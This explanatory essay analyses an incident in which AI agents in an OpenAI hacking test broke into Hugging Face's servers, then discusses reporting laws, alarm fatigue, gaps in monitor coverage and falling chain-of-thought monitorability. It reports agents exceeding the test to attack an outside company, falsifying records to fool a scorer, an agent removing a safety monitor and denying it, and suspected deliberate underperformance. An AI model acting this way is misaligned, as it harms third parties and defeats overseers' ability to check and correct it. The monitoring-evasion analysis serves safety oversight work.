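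The reviewers found that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, correcting OpenAI's first account, which said the models were trying to steal the answers. These agents already had a way to produce the answers but mistakenly believed that the scorer would also check how they had found them. Guarding the answers more closely would therefore not have stopped them, but giving them an acceptable way to report that a task was impossible might have.

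The investigation also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records the reviewers examined, to test whether they could fool the scorer. The reviewers found no large-scale falsification, but could not rule out that agents had deleted messages after gaining more powers on July 19. OpenAI found no sign that the tampering had affected the logs its monitors and graders read. Still, a company that wants to learn from an incident should keep its records where the agents cannot reach them, as Stoll did by using printers separate from the laboratory's computers.

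The external investigation concentrated on July 7 to 13 and did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. The reviewers therefore did not examine why the warnings in May and June had so little effect, which may be the most important question for anyone running a detector. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the reviewers stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

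The reviewers had so many records to read that they left much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes, and one described a plainly deceptive act too charitably. The reviewers did not catch Sol lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a version of the report posted on the forum LessWrong, objected that no other industry would call such an investigation independent, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse access in future. The reviewers acknowledged that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgment during drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. NASA avoids this problem because airlines cannot end NASA's access to pilots' reports.

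METR had proposed a more thorough process in July. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. Investigators could run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. They would also assess whether the company's remedies address the causes. OpenAI had already deactivated the main model and restricted research access to it, which makes another escape less likely but also makes it harder to find out why the first one happened.

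### The case for letting failures be seen

After the incident, some people in AI safety argued that the world was better off because OpenAI had not blocked the agents. If a monitor had stopped them at the first forbidden step, a few employees might have ended the test without telling anyone, and nobody would have known what the models would do. Instead, the break-in led to an outside investigation and stricter controls while the models were too weak to cause a catastrophe. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, had similarly warned in 2025 that controls on AI could prevent the medium-sized failures that persuade people to take larger risks seriously.

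This argument counts against responding to a detector as well as against blocking, so it goes further than the usual objection that blocking has too many drawbacks or destroys evidence. The benefit came from harm that nobody prevented. If OpenAI's new monitor had paged someone who then stopped the test, Hugging Face would have been safe, but the public might have heard nothing.

Ryan Greenblatt, later one of the outside reviewers, had disputed Kulveit's view before the incident. Greenblatt expected people to react about as strongly to catching an AI trying to escape as to discovering later that one had escaped. If so, companies could block every attempt and still have the evidence they need.

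OpenAI's behavior in July counts against this. It discovered on July 5 that agents had taken control of an internal service, and resumed evaluations two days later. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it paused some of its training, moved staff to safety work and quarantined the model. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had learned more by then and was also reacting to the capabilities of its upcoming model, Astra, but it responded far more strongly once an outsider had suffered harm. In May, two months before this incident became news, METR had also published 44 documented cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder.

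Supporters of letting failures happen should not credit the break-in with every response that followed. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that some members of Congress treated it as a reason to regulate advanced AI. But the text of the kill switch bill is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI admitted its involvement, and a separate bill on reporting AI incidents dates from late June.

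### Who pays for the lesson

Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used customers' accounts on four other services. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defenses. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security researcher Marcus Hutchins complained that OpenAI's announcement was public relations first and an admission of fault second.

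A rough calculation shows what the argument requires. Let *V* be the value of a strong public response, *p* the chance that a harmful incident provokes one, *q* the chance that a caught attempt does, and *D* the expected harm to outsiders. Letting the failure happen does more good than stopping it only if

(*p* − *q*)*V* > *D*.

Suppose *V* is 100, *p* is 80% and *q* is 20%, so the extra benefit is 60. If *D* is 30, letting the failure happen is better than stopping it. If companies had to publish their caught attempts and this raised *q* to 60%, the benefit would fall to 20, and stopping the failure would be better. The case for tolerating harm is therefore strongest where companies keep their near misses secret, and that secrecy can usually be changed without harming anyone.

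*D* is also hard to limit in advance. A 1% chance of a loss of 5,000 would add 50 to *D*, which would outweigh the benefit even at the lower *q*. The people who welcome the Hugging Face incident know that it ended without a catastrophe, but OpenAI did not know that it would while the agents were loose. OpenAI had turned off safeguards to measure hacking skill and believed that the test environment would contain the agents, so it had not chosen to accept the risk for the sake of learning.

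Even if the calculation were correct, OpenAI would not necessarily have been entitled to impose the harm on Hugging Face. The first users in a canary release can at least hope to benefit from a better product, but a company that never agreed to take part in a test has a much stronger complaint, particularly when the tester could have learned the same thing less harmfully.

The Hugging Face attack may also be a poor guide to future incidents. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the outside reviewers, calls it a major warning shot and possibly the last. If more capable models learn to conceal what they do, a policy of waiting for visible failures will produce fewer lessons as the stakes rise.

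### Playing out blocked actions in simulation

One proposed compromise is to block the action and then find out what the model would have done next. When a monitor blocks an action, a classifier rates how serious it is. If the rating is high enough, the model continues in a simulated environment, where another language model generates the results of its actions or a person supervises. Companies would have to publish their methods and the worst behavior they found. In terms of the calculation above, this would raise *q* while keeping *D* low.

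The approach is much better at showing what a model is willing to do than what it could have achieved. The agents in July used flaws that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew about, and a simulator could not have reliably predicted whether such an attack would succeed. It might have wrongly simulated a failure, making the agents look harmless.

Simulating one agent would also have missed much of what happened, since the attack depended on hundreds of agents sharing their discoveries. The simulation might never have begun, because the agents' early steps would probably have received low severity ratings. An agent that writes a note to ask whether anyone has a missing file does not look like it is starting a break-in. A company could also simulate a random sample of low-rated blocks, but investigating each one would take time and computing power.

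A model might also notice that its environment had become artificial after a block. The replays of coding tasks described earlier were fairly realistic, but each covered only a single turn, whereas a simulated break-in might have to last for days. Perhaps the harder problem is that outsiders may not care. They can dismiss a sentence about a simulated attack in a technical document more easily than a call from a company whose servers the agents have entered. Publishing the full record and having independent researchers run the simulation would make it harder to dismiss the attack as made up.

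### Would the law have required a report?

A legal duty to report failures could make companies less free to keep them private. Laws differ in whether they cover near misses and whether they cover models a company is still testing.

| Law or bill | Status | Deadline for reporting | Would it have covered the break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Without undue delay | Uncertain |
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or injury may be imminent | No, according to a state official |
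| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in 2027 | 72 hours | Probably the same as in California |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed in Congress | 15 days | Probably not, if the exemption for testing applies |

The EU AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These include incidents that lead to a death, seriously disrupt critical infrastructure or seriously harm property. The theft of code and data does not fit neatly into any of these categories. But OpenAI has signed a code of practice that calls for serious cybersecurity breaches to be reported within five days, which suggests that such a theft should be reported.

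The harder question under EU law is which model was responsible, because the act does not cover research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents ran on the internal research model and about 5% on Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. But Sol agents reproduced one of the attacks and copied private test data into a public dataset. Whether the incident was reportable in the EU might therefore depend on what the Sol agents did.

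California's SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. LawAI points out that three of them require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage. The break-in fell far short of these thresholds. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

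LawAI finds it far from clear whether the incident met this definition. The exclusion might not apply, because ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception. Some agents also falsified parts of their own records, but OpenAI found that the agents were trying to fool an automated grader and found little evidence that they tried to fool people. On August 10, Jonathan Snow of the California governor's emergency services office told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. OpenAI and the outside reviewers published their detailed findings more than two weeks later.

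This gap was partly deliberate. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, lawmakers narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm. The law does require large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal model use, but the state keeps these summaries confidential. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law.

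New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define critical safety incidents exactly as California does, according to LawAI. Officials would learn of incidents sooner under New York's shorter reporting deadline, but only of those that meet the definition.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover some incidents that cause no harm. These include a model concealing its actions from a monitor, and "loss-of-control" scenarios in which a model pursues a goal its developer did not intend. Both descriptions fit the agents' behavior well. However, the bill excludes anything in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and ExploitGym was a structured test. A regulator could argue that the attack stopped being part of the test once it reached another company's servers, but the bill does not settle the point. The bill also applies to companies that offer the technology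 to others, so it is doubtful whether a model used only inside OpenAI would count.

The message board first appeared in May during training, which is arguably not testing, so the exclusion might not apply to it. If the bill covers internal models at all, it might therefore have required a report about the message board but not about the break-in it led to. Congress could fix this by limiting the exclusion to behavior that stays inside the test environment. That would also suit the bill's sponsors, who want incident reports and preserved records "so we actually learn from failures", as the Office of Rep. Lieu puts it.

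Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, seems closer to what is needed after the incident. According to the online analysis *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill would require a report within 72 hours, and three of its four reporting triggers involve no harm. It could therefore cover some near misses as well as accidents. But Congress may also weaken existing duties. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws, possibly including California's reporting rules.

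None of the three state laws would clearly have required OpenAI to report what it found in May, June or early July, because those events had not hurt anyone. Yet heeding these warnings could have prevented the break-in, and they are the kind of event ASRS is meant to collect. A useful reporting law would cover any confirmed breach of a security boundary, even if no one was harmed or a monitor blocked it.

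It would also have to share the findings with other companies. The AI Kill Switch Act would exempt the nonpublic information that companies submit from freedom-of-information requests. This protects trade secrets and may encourage candor, but if the government publishes nothing else about an incident, a second company could repeat the first one's mistake, as TWA repeated United's. NASA can publish pilots' reports without names because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. So few companies build the most advanced AI models that readers would often guess which company an anonymous report described. Regulators could instead promptly publish the failure and its cause, and limit penalties for companies that report and fix their own accidental breaches.

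## How detection creates false assurance

*False assurance* is more confidence in a system's safety than its detectors justify. A reporting law can only reveal failures that somebody noticed. A company with nothing to report may have safe systems, or its detectors may have missed failures, or its staff may have dismissed alarms.

A detector can be imperfect without causing false assurance. A family that knows its smoke alarm misses one fire in ten can keep an extinguisher and check the stove before bed. Even an alarm that never misses a fire can cause false assurance if it hangs in a cellar where nobody can hear it.

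Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that a new agent has a dangerous fault, which would cause one failure during a month's trial. The month passes and the managers hear of no failure. If they would have heard of one 90% of the time, the chance that the agent has the fault falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%.

But perhaps 90% is only the detector's sensitivity in the sessions it monitors. If it monitors 90% of sessions, and staff act on only half of the real alarms, the managers would have heard of a failure 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 40.5% of the time. The chance of a fault is then about 13%, five times what they believe, because they mistook the detector's sensitivity for the reliability of the whole system.

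### Too many alarms

Staff may stop acting on alarms because most of them are false. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, works through the example of a small computer network with a couple of dozen users. The network produces a million log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each of which affects about ten records. Only 20 records in a million are therefore signs of an intrusion. The earlier formula for the share of alarms that are real gives these results:

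| False alarms | Real alarms if sensitivity is 100% | Real alarms if sensitivity is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100,000 harmless records | 67% | 58% |
| 1 per 10,000 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 per 1,000 | 2% | 1.4% |

With one false alarm per 100,000 records, a perfect detector flags all 20 intrusion records and about 10 harmless ones, so two alarms in three are real. With one false alarm per 1,000 records, it flags the same 20 and about 1,000 harmless ones. Sensitivity makes little difference to the share of real alarms in any row.

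Axelsson also groups the records into events of ten, which turns the last row into about 100 false alarms and two real ones a day. He expects that a security officer who gets so few real alarms would soon learn to ignore every alarm, even with enough time to investigate each one. This guess is plausible, but Axelsson did not test it, and he leaves open what share of false alarms an officer would tolerate.

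Even an officer who never loses interest can run out of time. If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, the officer can get through 48 of the 102 alarms in an eight-hour day. Choosing at random, the officer would find on average 47% of the intrusions, although the detector had flagged them all. If the company raised the detector's threshold so that it flagged only 80% of intrusions but gave 40 false alarms a day, the officer could investigate every alarm and would find 80% of the intrusions. A company should choose a threshold that its staff can keep up with, and measure how many failures they find at that setting.

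Another remedy is to have a second detector check the first one's alarms. If it forwards 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, the officer in the example gets about three alarms a day, of which nearly two are real. This works less well if the same harmless events trigger both detectors.

Each extra check can also discard real failures. OpenAI runs four automated layers of monitoring before a person responds. If each layer forwarded 90% of the real failures it received, only about 66% would reach a person. A company with such a system should measure the sensitivity of the whole chain, since each layer can perform well while the chain still misses many failures.

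A low base rate can also make a useless detector look accurate. In Axelsson's example, a detector that never flagged anything would classify 99.998% of records correctly. When a company reports that nearly everything its monitor passed was harmless, this may only mean that failures are rare.

### Alarms that nobody acts on

In late 2013, thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target, even though Target's detectors had raised alarms before any of the stolen data left its network. *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), by the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff, reconstructs the sequence of events.

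| Date in 2013 | What happened |
|---|---|
| September | An assessor certified that Target met the card industry's security standard |
| November 12 | Attackers entered the network, reportedly with a refrigeration contractor's login details |
| Around November 28 | Antivirus software detected malicious activity on a server |
| November 30 | Attackers installed software on the server to send out stolen data, and a second detection system, FireEye, raised urgent alerts |
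| December 2–3 | Attackers updated the software, setting off more alerts, and data began to leave |
| December 12 | The US Justice Department told Target about the breach |
| December 15 | Target confirmed the breach and removed most of the malicious software |

Target had about two days between the first FireEye alerts and the first transfer of data. FireEye could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security team had not allowed it to, so protection depended entirely on people responding to the alerts. Leaving a website's security policy in report-only mode has the same effect.

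The staff report suggests that the team may have taken the alerts for false alarms if the system raised them often, particularly since they carried the generic label "malware.binary". The team's reasons are uncertain because the report relied on press reports and outside analyses, and Target had not finished its own investigation. Star Tribune's *Target missed multiple data breach warnings, Senate report says* quotes testimony from John Mulligan, Target's chief financial officer, that security staff had evaluated some of the intruders' activity. If so, somebody looked at the evidence and misjudged it, much as OpenAI's responders did with the alert of June 27, 2026. Hiring more people to read alerts would not have solved that problem, but a rule specifying what staff must rule out before they dismiss an alert might have.

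The certificate probably added to the false assurance. Mulligan testified that Target had firewalls, malware detection, intrusion detection and tools to prevent data loss, and an assessor had approved its security two months before the attack. None of this showed whether staff would act on an alarm in time.

A company can test whether its staff respond to alarms quickly enough by holding unannounced drills. A manager plants harmless software that sets off a realistic alarm, then times how long the staff on duty take to contain it. The deadline should depend on how fast the harm could happen. A team that always responded within a day would have been quick enough at Target but too slow at OpenAI on July 19, when agents read the company's stored secrets less than three hours after the alert. If staff met the deadline in 59 drills out of 59, the company could be 95% confident that they would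 meet it at least 95% of the time, provided they couldn't tell the drills from real alarms.

### Gaps in coverage

A monitor cannot flag activity that never reaches it. Rein and Kaufman (2026) spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring, as it stood in July, on behalf of METR and Redwood Research. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reports that they found gaps in coverage and weaknesses that agents could in principle have used to avoid the monitoring.

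*AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (Reuters, 2026) reports an estimate that 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) puts the figure for internal coding agents at 99.2%, but reports that a technical gap left about 10% of that eligible traffic unmonitored from May to July. These figures imply that the monitor covered about 89% of the coding agents' traffic in those months. OpenAI's staff had noticed the gap before METR's review and fixed it during the review.

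A monitor that covers most traffic can still miss most failures. If it covers 75% of traffic, it will miss half of all failures when the unmonitored traffic fails three times as often as the rest. At 94% coverage, the unmonitored traffic would have to fail about 16 times as often. That is possible if the unmonitored work is unusually risky. When the review began, OpenAI's monitor did not cover reinforcement learning runs. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test that OpenAI had also left out of its chain-of-thought monitoring.

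OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring. By Astra's release in September, it was monitoring all of the model's internal work with tools, including training runs and evaluations, and had extended similar monitoring to customers. In October, OpenAI reported that it monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra. It also told METR and Redwood that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards. They have not checked the patches, and their review did not cover the new monitoring, so there is less outside evidence for the current system than for the one OpenAI ran in July.

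A company can look for gaps in its monitoring by comparing two independent records. Its computing bills show how much work its models did, and the monitor's log shows how much of that work it checked. Any work that appears only in the bills went unmonitored. The monitor should also send a regular signal that it is running, so that staff don't take a lack of alerts to mean nothing is wrong when the monitor is broken or has been removed. Constantin mentions an Astra agent at OpenAI that removed a safety monitor and then denied having done so.

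### Detectors that weaken

A monitor can become less sensitive when a company uses it on a new model, even if nobody has changed the monitor. *Monitorability* is how well a monitor can recognize a model's misbehavior from the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's system card for Astra reports a substantial fall in the monitorability of the model's chain of thought.

OpenAI tested how well a second model could answer questions about what Astra had done on a range of tasks. The second model could read only Astra's reasoning, only its actions, or both. It generally did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol when it read the reasoning alone or both together. It did better on Astra when it read only the actions, though partly because Astra hid a forbidden act less well in one test.

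The main cause was Astra's shorter reasoning, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, most of the difference disappeared at the longer lengths, though not in every test. This suggests that much of the fall came from Astra needing to write less, rather than hiding what it was doing.

Astra is also better than Sol and the older GPT-5.5 at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI asked the models to solve problems while following an arbitrary rule in their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. In chains of thought of roughly 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. A model that can do this on request might also be able to keep a harmful plan out of its reasoning, but the test doesn't show whether it would.

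OpenAI tested that ability more directly by instructing Astra to carry out sabotage in a simulated workplace without alerting the monitors. A monitor built for the test, which read both Astra's reasoning and its actions, caught nearly every attempt. The monitoring system OpenAI uses sometimes failed to give an attempt the top priority, which pages the security team. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the system in use, because OpenAI built the test monitor to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms. A company that used such a monitor daily might have the problem Axelsson described.

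OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal the reasoning for a difficult task inside unrelated text. If that is right, concealment is mostly a risk for misbehavior that takes little thought. But the range of tasks that models can do without written reasoning is growing. According to Transformer, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a human expert about half an hour, without writing out any reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

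### The dispute over Astra

OpenAI released Astra despite the fall in monitorability because its tests showed the model was better aligned than Sol. It also pointed out that most of the evidence of evasion came from tests in which it had told the model to evade. But Transformer reports that Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, was "deeply worried" about the trend and called monitorability a core part of the company's strategy with no good substitute. Marcus Williams, who worked on OpenAI's monitoring, feared that Astra was deliberately doing poor work on safety tasks it disliked.

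Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt was extremely concerned that Astra could apparently solve hard competition mathematics problems without writing anything down. The alignment results did not reassure him, because he thought a drop from frequent misbehavior to almost none on particular tests suggested that OpenAI had suppressed those behaviors without removing the motives behind them.

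The disagreement is partly about whether good alignment results can make up for a weaker monitor. They can to some extent, since a model that misbehaves less often gives a monitor less to catch. Some of the results also came from checking what Astra did and did not depend on its reasoning. But tests cover only the situations their designers thought of, and OpenAI relies on monitoring to discover the others. After the release, OpenAI added a note to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not prove the model is reliable in every setting.

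How much confidence should remain depends on the kind of failure. OpenAI's tests indicate that many highly destructive acts would be obvious from the actions alone, so shorter reasoning should matter less for detecting them. Deliberate underperformance is much harder to detect, because bad work looks the same whether the model is unable or unwilling to do better. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that it would probably not catch Astra doing this covertly, so a lack of alarms is almost no evidence that it isn't happening.

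A company should remeasure its monitor's sensitivity for every new model. Suppose the company in the opening example had perfect coverage and response, and assumed its monitor was still 90% sensitive when it was only 60% sensitive on the new model. After a month without alarms, managers would believe there was a 2.4% chance of a dangerous fault, but the true figure would be 9%. The less sensitive monitor would also raise fewer alarms, which managers might take as a sign of progress.

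### Taking more risk because of a monitor

*Risk compensation* occurs when people respond to a safety measure by taking more risks. A company with a monitor might release a model sooner, give its agents more access or remove a defense, which could cancel the benefit of even a good monitor.

Researchers have studied the effect most closely in road safety, with mixed results. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to mandatory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, which offset the lives it saved. In a 2003 study of American seat-belt laws, the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that higher seat-belt use reduced deaths, and found no significant evidence of more dangerous driving. People apparently do not always respond to a safety measure by taking more risks.

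The comparison with AI is loose. A seat belt protects a driver who has misjudged the risk, but a detector protects nobody until someone responds, so it leaves less room for extra risk. In the earlier example, where a company ran 10,000 agent tasks a month, the detector and the response to it reduced the yearly loss from 12,000 to 10,800. If the company felt safer and gave its agents 11% more tasks, the loss would return to about 12,000. With the fix that removed 70% of failures, the company could more than double the number of tasks before the loss reached that level.

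Taking on more work can be reasonable, since the extra tasks may be worth more than the extra losses, but it is a mistake if the company counts on protection that the detector doesn't provide. The company should therefore recalculate the total expected loss whenever it expands what its agents may do.

It is hard to tell from a company's decisions whether monitoring has made it less careful, because nobody can observe what it would have done with the same model and no monitor. OpenAI released Astra with more monitoring than any earlier model, and might have waited longer without it. But after the Hugging Face incident, it also added stricter isolation, encryption of the model's files and an alignment test that a model must pass before internal use, and it paused work that did not meet the new rules. So OpenAI apparently was not using monitoring to replace its other defenses.

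To measure the effect on individual developers, a company could give two randomly chosen groups the same agents and monitoring, but tell only one group about the monitoring. If the developers who knew about it approved more of the agents' actions without reading them, they would be compensating. OpenAI warns developers against this in its documentation, saying that the monitor can miss problems and that they should keep other safeguards, including human approval for important actions. The experiment would show whether developers follow this advice.

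### What would justify confidence

A company can justify confidence in its monitoring by measuring how often the whole system works. METR (2026) argues that measurements of a monitor's performance could inform how much and what kind of monitoring a company needs to use a powerful agent safely. The most informative test covers every step at once. Testers plant failures across the places agents work, including the least convenient, and count how many the staff stop before the harm would have happened.

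If staff stop 51 of 60 planted failures in time, the system's estimated success rate is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 92%. More tests would narrow this interval. Planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones. Testers can partly address this by planting some simple mistakes and instructing a capable model to hide others as well as it can. Real failures will usually be harder to spot than the simple mistakes and easier than the hidden ones, so the two success rates give a rough range for real failures. That range may not hold for the next model, which could be better at hiding failures.

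The company should also decide before the test what result would make it stop. Otherwise, managers who want to release a model may find reasons to accept whatever result they get. For example, a company could commit to suspending an agent's access to sensitive systems if staff stop fewer than 80% of planted failures. A system whose true success rate is 85% would fall below that limit by chance about 11% of the time with 60 tests, but less than 2% of the time with 240. A company worried about needless pauses can therefore run more tests instead of weakening the rule.

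OpenAI has promised a stop rule of this kind but has not published the limit. The Astra system card commits the company to accepting no loss of monitorability beyond a certain point unless it finds new ways to show that its models' alignment carries over to new situations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised at the launch to "withhold scaling until we can regain enough confidence". Transformer objects that nobody outside the company can tell what the limit is, or why Astra didn't already exceed it. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep adjusting its measures while they are new, but it could still give its current limit to an outside evaluator, who could later check whether the company had kept to it.

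Outside checks are also useful because a company's own staff may share its blind spots. Rein and Kaufman had access to OpenAI's code and the monitor's instructions, interviewed about a dozen employees and gave the company a 61-page internal report. Their review is much better evidence than a certificate like Target's, which evidently did not depend on how staff would handle a real alarm. But an outside check becomes outdated as the company changes its models and monitors, and this three-week review ended before Astra's release. Companies therefore need to repeat such checks and have the reviewers test the fixes for problems found last time.

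A check is easier to interpret when the company has already written down what it believes. METR (2026) reported in March that a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic had found several new vulnerabilities, but none that severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Readers can use that result to update a specific argument, which they couldn't do with only a list of vulnerabilities.

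### What the companies claim

OpenAI calls alignment the "primary lever" for preventing misaligned behavior, and does not claim that monitoring makes Astra safe. It values monitoring mainly for showing how its models behave, but also for some extra protection. This is a sensible way to describe a monitor that is losing sensitivity, and it makes false assurance about the monitor less likely. But OpenAI's confidence then depends mostly on its evidence that Astra is aligned. That evidence has weaknesses too, including frequent signs in Astra's reasoning that it suspected it was being tested.

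Anthropic's August 2026 risk report makes a similar argument in more detail. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe misalignment that is both unknown and present in most situations. If they did, it considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. One limitation listed in the report is that models may be better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes. Like OpenAI, Anthropic relies more on its models being aligned than on catching them if they are not.

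A safety argument that relies on both testing and monitoring is weaker if the same mistake could undermine both. Suppose a company puts the chance that its model is dangerously misaligned at 2%, and the chance that its monitors would fail to catch such a model at 40%. If the two were independent, the risk of an undetected misaligned model would be 0.8%. But a misaligned model that had passed the company's tests would probably be good at concealment, and so more likely to evade the monitors. If that raised the monitors' chance of failure to 90%, the risk would more than double, to 1.8%.

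Monitors that read a model's internal activity might reduce this problem, because they do not depend on what the model writes. In December 2026, Lindsey said that a current priority for Anthropic's interpretability team was monitoring for misalignment that models do not put into words. The company already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to serve as a primary defense. Until they are, Korbak's worry that monitorable reasoning has no good substitute applies to Anthropic as well as OpenAI.
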